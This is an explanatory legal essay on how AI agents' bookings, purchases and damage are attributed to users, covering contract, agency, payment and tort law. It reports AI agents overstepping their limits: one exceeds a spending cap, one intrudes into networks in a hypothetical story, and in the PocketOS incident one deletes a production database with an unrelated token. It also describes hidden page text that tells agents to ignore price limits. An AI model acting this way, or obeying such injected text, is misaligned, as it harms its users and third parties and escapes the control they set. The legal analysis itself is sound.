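# Attributing AI agents' actions to the people behind them: legal liability and the duty to disclose

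## What does it mean to attribute an AI agent's action to a person?

To attribute an AI agent's action is to treat it as the act of a particular person or organisation. Contract, tort and criminal law apply to persons, so each needs a way to connect what an agent did to someone who can be held responsible for it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. People use agents to shop, book, negotiate, publish and log in to online services, often with businesses that never meet the person behind the software. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) finds no settled legal definition of such systems. It quotes Singapore's governance framework of January 2026, which gives a working definition but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

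### One booking and the parties to it

Suppose a diner tells an agent to book a table for two on Friday evening. The agent opens the restaurant's booking page, picks a time, types in the diner's name and phone number, and enters a card number because the restaurant charges for no-shows. It asks for five seats by mistake.

Restaurants report this sort of error. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026), a New York restaurant owner complains that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most likely to contain mistakes, such as a table for five when two people are coming. Some customers then dispute the cancellation fee in emails several pages long. Nobody knows how common these problems are. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can reserve tables, in Britain on 24 November 2026. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations*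 (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that there are no comprehensive figures on the disruption to British restaurants.

The diner is the agent's user and its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The restaurant is the counterparty. Several companies stand between them. The provider offers the agent as a service, and the developer made the underlying AI model (one company may do both). There is often a booking platform too. For example, OpenTable is a partner of Muse, and PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement between Yelp and OpenAI. Each party typically has different information about what happened.

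| Party | Part in the booking | What it typically knows |
|---|---|---|
| Diner | Gives the instruction | That the table was for two |
| Provider | Runs the agent | The diner's account, the instruction, the agent's steps |
| Developer | Made the model | Little about this booking, unless it also runs the model |
| Booking platform | Takes the reservation | A name, contact details, technical data about the connection |
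| Payment company | Handles the card | The cardholder |
| Restaurant | Holds the table | A name, a time and a party of five |

Only the provider is likely to have both the "two" and the "five" on file.

The website's own logs are of limited help. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site that recorded about as much as a site can: the visitor's internet address, the time of each request, the technical details of the connection, and every click, scroll and mouse movement. Much of this data looks ordinary when the visitor is an agent. Many agents use a normal browser, which identifies itself with a generic label, and some run on the user's own computer, so their traffic comes from a home address like any other customer's. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested seven agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that shields websites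 from unwanted traffic, and it detected one.

Behaviour is more revealing, since some agents paste text where a person would type it, or jump straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Wang and colleagues used such clues to detect all seven of their agents. Kang and colleagues told six types of agent apart from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy, though on a site they had designed for the purpose. Such a classifier may identify the product, such as ChatGPT, but it cannot show who was using it, what that person had asked for, or whether they would have approved of what the agent did. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that behaviour cannot serve as an agent's identity, because the same agent given the same instruction may act differently the next time.

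It can also be hard to tell over the telephone whether a caller is a person or an AI agent. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a voice that sounded human but slightly off. When he asked whether it was a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." People can also be mistaken for AI agents. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reports that people in a call centre were making some of the calls in a test of Meta's Muse AI agent.

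### Whose act, who pays, and who must be told

Three legal questions hang on the booking, and discussions of AI agents often run them together.

Attributing an AI agent's action to a person means treating it as that person's act. If an agent books five seats for a diner and the law treats the booking as the diner's act, then the diner has reserved five seats, whatever they meant to do.

Liability concerns who must pay or face punishment, which may not be the person to whom the act is attributed. The diner might owe the restaurant its fee and still have a claim against the provider whose software changed the booking from two people to five. A person can also be liable without anyone else's act being attributed to them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that, in American law, someone who carelessly selects or supervises a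 helper is liable for their own carelessness.

Disclosure concerns who must learn what about the agent, and when. An agent's action can be attributed to a principal, and bind that principal, even if the agent does not mention them. The common law has long had rules for such undisclosed principals, whose existence the counterparty does not know of.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "legal attribution gap" for several of these questions: for whom the agent acts, with what authority, whether that person has the legal capacity to act, and what rights and obligations follow. The list is useful, though its last item concerns liability rather than attribution. Under the paper's proposal, the answers must also be available as fast as the agent acts. That seems too strict for a dinner booking. The restaurant only needs to know before the reservation whether to hold the table, and a court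 can decide who owes the fee months later if someone kept the records. The requirement makes more sense for an irreversible payment.

Disclosure needs dividing further, because a counterparty might want to know quite different things:

- **Automation disclosure** tells the counterparty that software is acting. Strauss got this, once he asked.
- **Identity disclosure** tells the counterparty who the principal is. The bot's reply to Strauss contained nothing of the kind.
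- **Proof of authority** is evidence that the principal permitted this agent to take this action, for instance a digitally signed record that allows a table for two and a deposit of up to £50.

Any of these can come without the others. The restaurant in the example received a name, which is weak identity disclosure because anyone can type one, but it had no sign that software had typed it. Only proof of authority would have exposed the mistake, because a restaurant that knew it was dealing with software, and exactly whose, would still have set five places.

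*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. The developers of only seven agents published the stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that would let a website check an agent's stated identity.

The person behind an agent can be disclosed to someone other than the counterparty. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking agents to people with car number plates. Other road users see a number, and a registry connects the number to a person. The paper stresses that linking an agent to someone does not require publishing that person's name, which might be available only to authorised parties. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national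 system like this, in which no business learns who the principal is and only a legal authority can find out. Such a system provides traceability, which means that a court or authority can find the principal afterwards, whether or not the counterparty ever knew.

What a counterparty needs disclosed, and when, depends on its goal. For a restaurant that wants compensation for an empty table, traceability after the event is enough. A restaurant that wants to turn bots away needs automation disclosure before it accepts the booking, and the diner's name would not help it do that.

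### From the action to the agent, and from the agent to the principal

He and colleagues argue that someone harmed by an agent needs a reliable way to trace the harmful action to a definite legal person. They note that watching an anonymous agent, even in perfect detail, may not identify a defendant. Several of them work for bodies involved in running the Chinese system, so they have an interest in its merits, but their analysis of how to trace an action applies to any system. A court needs evidence of which agent took the action and evidence of whom that agent was working for, and it then combines the two. For the dinner booking, the platform's records might show which agent made the booking, and the provider's account records might show that the agent was working for the diner.

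Chan and colleagues use "agent instance" to mean the model as it runs for one particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Huge numbers of people may be running instances of the same model at once, so if we know only that Claude took an action, we learn almost nothing about who was behind it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use a story set in 2030 to show how badly tracing an AI agent's action to a person can fail in an ordinary home. A householder taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network and others consult a service built on OpenAI's GPT-7. Meanwhile, small open-source Qwen agents probe the router and look for nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them and, twenty minutes later, announces that the connection can improve by 60%.

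After three months, FBI officers visit the householder. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, by exploiting known weaknesses and default passwords. The officers say this is a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer intrusion. The householder asks Claude to look into it. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service, where something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the proposed routes. MeshBoost says its AIs only relay what users supply. Claude, GPT and Alexa all report that they stayed within the householder's settings. The Qwen instances no longer exist, and nobody says the build that approved the route is theirs.

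The investigators lack what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a tie between each action of an AI and some human principal. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. With thin identity, investigators would know whom to look into, but would still have to determine whether that person is guilty. "Thick" identity, by contrast, would sort AIs into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise the AIs directly. Arbel and colleagues hope to achieve this through registered companies run by AIs.

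The title of their article suggests that the law must first count the agents, which is only partly true for thin identity. All seventeen copies of Claude worked for the same householder, so a court interested in the householder has little need to tell them apart. It becomes harder to tell whose agent acted when agents of different principals interact. If the contractor's log gives only the name "Claude", the entry could equally refer to one of the householder's copies, a MeshBoost agent or a stranger's impostor.

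Swarms, which are already on sale, make such meetings more common. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Work may also pass between companies. Gabison and Xian describe a market in which a coordinating agent hands tasks to teams of specialised agents, whose providers often get their models from other firms. Each handover needs a record, and a different company may hold each one. After an instance shuts down, as the Qwens did, only these records remain.

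The link from agent to principal also has weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that some online services can tie an action only to a pseudonymous account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, possibly without an account with any provider. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent under sanction could copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. Even an intact link can lead to the wrong person. He and colleagues warn of straw principals, real people named on the record when someone else is responsible.

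Users may not want to fix these problems. Arbel and colleagues argue that even a careful user has some reason to prefer that their agent's actions be hard to trace, because simply running an agent exposes them to liability.

Most of this doesn't apply to the dinner booking, which involves one agent, one account and one payment card. Ordinary business records are probably enough to trace it to a person. Sometimes an action can be traced to a person, but it is hard to decide whether that person is liable. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates subordinate agents that copy protected material on a vast scale. Everyone may know whose agent it was, but that doesn't settle whether the user should be liable for copying they never asked for.

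### Why the agent is not a defendant, or an agent in law

A lawsuit needs a defendant that the law recognises as a person, such as a human being or a company, and AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues put it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that software also has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so a restaurant that somehow won a judgment against the booking agent would have nothing to collect. *Operational Agency* cites a 2022 American ruling that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Patent Act, but that ruling interprets one statute and does not settle the status of software everywhere. Legislatures gave companies legal personality and could in principle extend it to software.

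The word "agent" does not help either. In American law, an agency relationship arises when a principal shows that another is to act on their behalf, the other consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The diner's instruction plausibly meets the first requirement, but software cannot consent in the legal sense, as Gabison and Xian also conclude. That alone rules out an agency relationship. Cheong and colleagues add that control is divided among several parties: one company trains the model, another may host it, a third adds its own hidden instructions, and the user writes a prompt. This objection is weaker, because employers also direct people whose training and habits came from elsewhere, and the diner can still cancel the booking.

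*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the same paper, concludes that if anyone is the agent in the legal sense, it is the business that deploys the software. It also shows how easily the roles can change. When a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent for a cheap flight, the airline is the principal and the traveller is the counterparty, however helpful the software may be.

Regulators already focus on the companies behind AI agents rather than the software. Before Muse launched in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, got Meta to change its terms. Business Quarter reports that the authority considers personal AI agents subject to existing consumer law and expects providers to explain their products' limits and give customers real control over how much an agent may do on its own.

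## Who is bound when an agent makes a contract?

A traveller tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", expecting to pay about $300. The agent books a non-refundable one-night stay for $900. It enters the traveller's name and card number on the hotel's website and ticks the box to accept the hotel's terms.

A traveller who personally booked that room without noticing the price would owe the $900. A hotel cannot know what a guest is thinking, so contracts generally depend on what each side reasonably appeared to agree to. When the agent makes the booking, the hotel receives the same form with the same name on it, but the traveller has never seen the room or the price and may deny that the booking was theirs.

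### What the American statutes settle

Two American statutes deal with contracts made by software. They are the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Both define an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing each one. That definition seems broad enough to cover a modern AI agent.

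Under section 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The traveller therefore can't escape the contract by arguing that nobody intended this particular booking. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law.

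Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which a party may prove with any kind of evidence. This test is close to circular, and the drafters acknowledged that they were not changing the existing law of attribution. They explained that a person can act through an electronic agent, which they regarded as a tool. They gave the example of a company's computer that orders goods when its inventory data falls within set parameters.

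Software of that kind follows a rule its owner chose, but the traveller chose no rule about price and did not design the model the agent used to pick the hotel. The drafters wrote for programs that stay within preset instructions, but noted that software might one day learn from experience and devise its own instructions, and that courts could then adapt the definition. Section 9 also treats the effect of attributing an act to someone as a separate question, which depends on the circumstances. A court could therefore find that the booking was the traveller's act and still set it aside for mistake.

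Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return what they received and have had no benefit from it. A traveller who typed "5 nights" instead of "1" on a hotel website with no confirmation page could cancel under this rule. The rule doesn't cover an error by the traveller's own agent, which the drafters classed as a system error and left mainly to the general law of mistake. A person who delegates a booking therefore gives up a small protection, though most booking sites have a confirmation page, so the rule wouldn't apply anyway.

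The chapter of the U.S. Code titled *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The chapter does not define attribution, and it preserves almost all other law on people's rights and obligations. In a 2026 overview, the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the attribution requirement as giving courts discretion to decide when attribution is appropriate.

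States can displace the federal rule in their own law by adopting UETA. New York has its own signature statute instead, so the condition in the federal rule applies to a booking under New York law. A court must look elsewhere to decide whose booking it was.

In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood (2025) call it well settled that agents can form contracts for their users under UETA. That is fair when an agent does what its user asked, but the statutes help much less when it does something else.

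### When the software belongs to the business

Attribution is easiest when customers deal directly with a company's own software. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly suggested that Moffatt could claim the discount after buying the ticket. Air Canada refused the refund. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

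Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission", as the law firm Lerners reports. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave inaccurate information, and caused a loss when Moffatt relied on it. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the airline was careless because it did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

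Sookman (2024) considers the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is also narrow, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and it awarded compensation for a careless statement without deciding whether the chatbot had made a contract. The case also did not involve software acting for a customer.

If the hotel's own chatbot had wrongly described the $900 room as refundable, that would still help the traveller. But Moffatt personally read the airline chatbot's answer and relied on it. If only the traveller's agent read the hotel's statement, the traveller would have to persuade a court that relying on it through software is enough.

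### Actual, implied and apparent authority

When a human agent, meaning a person who acts for another (the principal), makes a contract, who is bound under the common law depends on what authority the agent had. Actual authority, which can be express or implied, covers whatever the principal's words and conduct reasonably lead the human agent to think is permitted. Stern and Greenwood's example of implied authority is a bar manager in charge of the menu who orders supplies for mocktails in January.

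Apparent authority protects the counterparty. It arises when the principal's own conduct leads the counterparty reasonably to believe that the human agent may make the deal. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she is authorised, but they leave out that her employer must have done something to make her claim believable, such as giving her the job title. The same would apply to software. If an AI agent tells a hotel that it may spend $900, that statement would not create apparent authority unless the traveller had done something to back it up.

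Strictly, none of this applies to an AI agent, which cannot consent to act for anyone. But a court could apply the rules by analogy. Baker McKenzie suggest that it would then look at the permissions, credentials and instructions that a person gave the AI agent, and at how the agent's authority was presented to others. Alternatively, the provider could be the traveller's legal agent, with the software as its tool. Stern and Greenwood think this is possible where the provider operates the AI agent. The provider would then owe the traveller heavy duties of loyalty, which gives providers a reason to disclaim the role in their terms.

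A human assistant told to "book a good hotel in New York" would have implied authority to choose the hotel, hand over card details and accept ordinary terms. Whether that authority covers a non-refundable $900 booking depends on what the assistant knew. If every previous booking had cost about $300, a sensible assistant would have asked before paying three times as much, and certainly before giving up the right to cancel. If the traveller usually stayed in expensive hotels, or a large conference had filled the city, $900 might be what a good hotel cost. An AI agent holds no beliefs in the legal sense, so the workable test is what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the same instruction and history.

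If the traveller had written "no more than $300", a human assistant would have had no actual authority to book at $900. Apparent authority doesn't obviously bind the traveller either, because the hotel received an ordinary web form and thought it was dealing with the guest, so it had no belief about any agent's powers.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that give a human agent less authority than a counterparty would reasonably have assumed had it known of the principal. A hotel would assume that someone sent to book a room may pay the advertised price. By that reasoning, the traveller owes the $900 and must seek compensation from the provider. Treating the agent as a tool leads to the same result more quickly, because the spending limit is then just an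 intention the traveller never communicated to the hotel.

The two approaches can lead to different results when the traveller never asked for a purchase, for example if the instruction was "compare some good hotels" and the agent booked one. A person asked only for a list would have no authority to buy anything, and could not normally create that authority by filling in the traveller's name. A court that treats the agent as a tool could more easily hold the traveller to the booking, because the traveller gave it a card number and switched it on. American courts have not settled which approach applies. The tool approach is simpler for hotels, but it places the risk on a user who may have been unable to foresee the purchase.

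A principal can also authorise an unauthorised deal after the fact, by learning of it and accepting it. This is called ratification, and Stern and Greenwood expect courts to consider it for AI agents as well. A traveller who sees the $900 confirmation and stays the night will find it hard to argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

### What the hotel knew: the UNCITRAL rules

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) sets out more direct rules. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, published it with a guide for legislators. The UN General Assembly recommended it to states in December 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, and in May 2026 the drafters of a related project still expected legislation to take time.

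Kern's *From Code to Consent* shows why traders might want a common rule. Germany has no statute on who is bound, and most scholars there treat AI as its user's tool, reasoning that whoever uses it shows a general intention to make contracts. The United Arab Emirates has a statute that gives legal capacity to technological means of trading and holds the business owner liable for what they do. Kern adds that a party to a cross-border deal may always use its own country's law to deny that it agreed, but this overstates the European rule, which allows it only where it would be unreasonable to judge the party's conduct by the law governing the contract.

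Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. Failing that, the action belongs to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". The guide explains this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and lists some relevant factors:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
- who benefited
- the nature and purpose of the contract
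- trade customs and the parties' past practice

The traveller has a stronger link to the booking than the provider does, because the traveller set the task and gets the room in New York, while the provider only controls much of how the agent works. Under article 7, it does not matter that the result was unexpected. Agency law still applies. If a secretary had used the agent to book for the traveller, the action would first be attributed to the secretary, and the ordinary rules on authority would then connect it to the traveller.

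Article 8 covers some of the consequences of attribution, which Article 7 leaves open. UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because many delegates thought existing contract law was sufficient or feared interfering with it. By default, whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. The other party loses the right to rely on the system's action only if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. The table applies these two conditions to versions of the hotel booking.

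| What happened | Could the objecting party reasonably have expected it? | Should the other side have known? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book a good hotel"; agent pays $900 | Probably, since the traveller set no limit | No | Traveller must pay |
| Traveller sets a $300 cap; agent pays $900 | Arguably not | No, the hotel never saw the cap | Traveller must pay |
| Hotel hides text on its page telling agents to ignore price limits | Arguably not | Yes, the hotel planned it | Hotel cannot rely on the booking |
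| A stranger plants the same text in a guest review | Arguably not | Usually not | Traveller must pay |
| A software fault lists the $900 room at $9; agent books it | No (here the hotel objects) | Yes, a reasonable guest would suspect an error | Traveller cannot insist on $9 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the second condition. The first is likely to become harder to meet, because the test is what a user could reasonably have expected. As more people learn that agents exceed their limits, a court may decide that a sensible user should expect it.

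The stranger's review is the most troubling case in the table. The guide confirms that article 8 covers interference by third parties, but the traveller loses unless the hotel had reason to know of it. This has some logic, because the hotel is as innocent as the traveller, and the traveller chose to send software that a hidden sentence could redirect. But the hotel, or its booking platform, runs the page and could remove the text. A court that asked what the business ought to have known might expect more of a platform once other guests had complained.

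If the hotel saw proof of the agent's authority, including the $300 cap, before it accepted the booking, its legal position would change under almost any of these rules. It could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $900, and it would know that the traveller did not expect the charge. Article 9 of the Model Law leaves any duty to disclose information about an automated system to other legislation.

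### Whose knowledge counts? *Quoine v B2C2*

If the right to cancel a contract depends on what the other side knew, courts must decide whose knowledge counts when both sides used software. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about cryptocurrency trades that nobody saw until they were complete.

Quoine ran a trading platform and did about 98% of the market-making on it, placing buy and sell orders so that others always had someone to trade with. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Quoine's orders stopped, leaving fewer orders on the platform. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers, who had borrowed ether to trade with, no longer had enough collateral. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.

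The best price available was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. A trading firm, B2C2, had programmed its software to offer ether at that price whenever the order book contained too little data to work from, so that it would always have a price. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts paid roughly 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

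Four of the five judges held that contracts made this way stood despite the error, and that Quoine had broken its own terms, under which completed orders were irreversible. A contract formed when one program accepted another's offer, even though the parties did not know about the trades. The majority refused to consider what the traders would have said face to face, because the traders had chosen a way of dealing that gave them no chance to review a trade before it was made.

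Under Singapore law, a one-sided mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other party knew of it. A court may also intervene if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Since no person at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, the majority examined the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the contracts were made. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he had set the price mainly to protect his firm. The customers' mistake also did not qualify, because their wrong assumption that the platform would work properly was about circumstances, not the terms of the trade.

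Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 had answered that question the next morning, when it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed the trades to be cancelled, since this could be done without harming B2C2 or anyone else.

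The disagreement would matter if a hotel posted a placeholder rate of $75,000 for a $300 room it did not want to sell, the same multiple as in *Quoine*, and a traveller's agent booked it. On the majority's approach, the traveller might well owe the money, because the hotel set the rate to discourage bookings, not to trap anyone, and the traveller's mistake was to trust the agent. Lord Mance would release the traveller from the contract. Article 8 probably would too, because a reasonable hotelier ought to know that no guest expects to pay $75,000. American mistake law also gives relief in some cases where the other party had reason to know of the error, provided the mistaken party did not bear the risk.

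His approach seems better suited to AI agents. The majority looked to the programmer because B2C2's software was deterministic, a point the judges stressed repeatedly. The same input always produced the same output, so the software's behaviour could be traced to a person's choices. An agent built on a language model is not deterministic in this way, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose state of mind should count when such a system makes the contract.

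The majority's test is hard to apply to the room mistakenly listed at $9, because the developer's engineers had never heard of the hotel, the provider's staff saw nothing, and the traveller was asleep. If the traveller had told the agent to "grab pricing mistakes before hotels fix them", the intention to exploit an error would be plain, and the test would work well. If the instruction was "book a good hotel", there may be no person who knew of the error or meant to exploit it, even if the agent logged that the price looked wrong. No rule decides whether a line in a log counts as the traveller's knowledge. UNCITRAL considered adding a provision on state of mind but left the matter to judges. Lord Mance's question can be answered without finding a programmer, since any reasonable guest would recognise $9 as an error.

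### Agreeing the answer in advance

The majority in *Quoine* observed that the parties could have bargained for a right to review trades but had not. Quoine had published a warning that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of its contract with B2C2. Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on such terms in advance.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses for this purpose. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, is developing them with UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved. The clauses are for contracts between businesses, or between a platform and its business users.

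Suppose a company whose staff travel often has such a contract with a hotel chain. Under the basic clause, whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of its actions. The draft then has four alternatives for an unexpected outcome:

- **Option A** releases the company automatically.
- **Option B** lets it object promptly, after which both sides review the booking and may agree to release it.
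- **Option C** releases it but requires prompt notice, and also allows it to keep the booking by giving notice of that instead.
- **Option D** releases it only if it gives prompt notice, and otherwise holds it to the booking.

Option A leaves the hotel unsure whether it has sold the room. Option B gives the company little more than a right to ask, because the clause provides no way to settle a disagreement. Option C requires notice but does not specify what happens if none arrives. Option D also requires notice and seems the most practical for hotels, which can often resell a room if they hear early enough.

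Much depends on what "unexpected" means, and the draft defines it in three ways. The first covers actions outside the limits in the contract, the second covers actions the parties could not reasonably have expected, and the third covers departures from the settings or objectives that the user gave the system. Only the third would release a company that had set a $300 cap in its own software without mentioning it in the contract, though the draft also obliges each party to make its settings match what the parties agreed. None of the definitions would help much if the company had asked only for "a good hotel", unless $900 is so far from its normal spending that nobody could reasonably have expected it.

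The clauses also let the parties specify which systems they may use, and put more of the risk on a party that uses a different one. That would suit a hotel chain that trusts some agents and not others. A consumer making a single booking has no such contract and has usually accepted the hotel's standard terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that consumer versions of the clauses would have to change to satisfy the law on unfair terms. The institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025, but those are proposals for legislation.

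### Getting the money back from the card company

In practice, the traveller would probably call the bank first. Under payment rules, the bank can return the $900 quickly without deciding whether there was a contract. The hotel can still sue the traveller for the price if the bank reverses the charge, and the traveller can still argue in court that the booking was invalid if the bank refuses.

American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Truth in Lending Act defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Whether the limit covers a purchase by an AI agent therefore depends partly on whether the agent had authority. An AI agent is also not a person, so the bank can argue that the traveller used the card by means of software.

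The rules for debit cards are harsher. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card, or other means of access, within two business days of learning of the loss or theft generally loses no more than $50, and the limit rises with delay. However, this protection excludes payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop honouring that person's payments. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed. An agent that exceeds a $300 cap looks very similar, and the traveller bears the excess because they gave it the card details on purpose.

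If hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into revealing the card number, a criminal's purchases with that number are unauthorised in the ordinary sense. If the text instead causes the agent to buy the $900 room, the payment comes from software that the traveller chose and equipped with a card. A hijacked agent resembles both the thieves and the careless relatives that legislators had in mind when they wrote the rules.

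Card networks also have their own procedure, the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The accepted grounds include fraud, a service that was never provided and a service that was not as described. The hotel can answer all of these, because the room was available and matched its description, and the page showed the price. No standard ground fits a customer whose agent misjudged what they wanted. Calling the charge fraudulent would be untrue, and would hurt hotels if customers did it routinely. A signed payment instruction containing the cap would at least let the bank check the charge against it.

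European law comes closer to addressing the traveller's complaint. If the card had been European and the hotel in Paris, the Second Payment Services Directive might have allowed a refund even of an authorised payment. This applies to payments made through the merchant if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending. An instruction to book "a good hotel" states no amount, but the bank would reply that the agent approved exactly €900 at the checkout. The refund would then depend on whether the agent's approval counts as the traveller's. European banks also often ask customers to confirm the amount of an online payment themselves, and a traveller who had confirmed €900 would have a weak case for a refund.

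## When is a user liable for harm caused by careless use of an agent?

The $900 hotel booking raised the question of who has to pay for an agent's purchase. An agent can also do damage, for example by deleting a company's records or publishing a false accusation. The person harmed may have no contract with anyone involved, and would then sue in tort, the branch of civil law that compensates people for wrongful harm.

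An injured person can seek compensation from the agent's user in two main ways. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the user was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Courts developed that rule for human employees, and lawyers disagree about whether it should cover software.

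### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026).

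The agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, which works like a password, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

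The next day, a Saturday, rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), confirms that PocketOS got all its data back.

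Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane demanded an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, beginning with one against guessing. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, but it is better evidence of what the agent's instructions contained. Crane says the rules match Cursor's published wording and PocketOS's own.

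Suppose that a rental business sues PocketOS over its lost Saturday. (PocketOS may have claims of its own against Cursor and Railway.)

### Duty of care

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill, sets out what the rental business would have to prove in California: that PocketOS owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused its injury and resulted in damage. The duty comes from section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. That wording covers someone using an agent, just as it covers someone driving a car.

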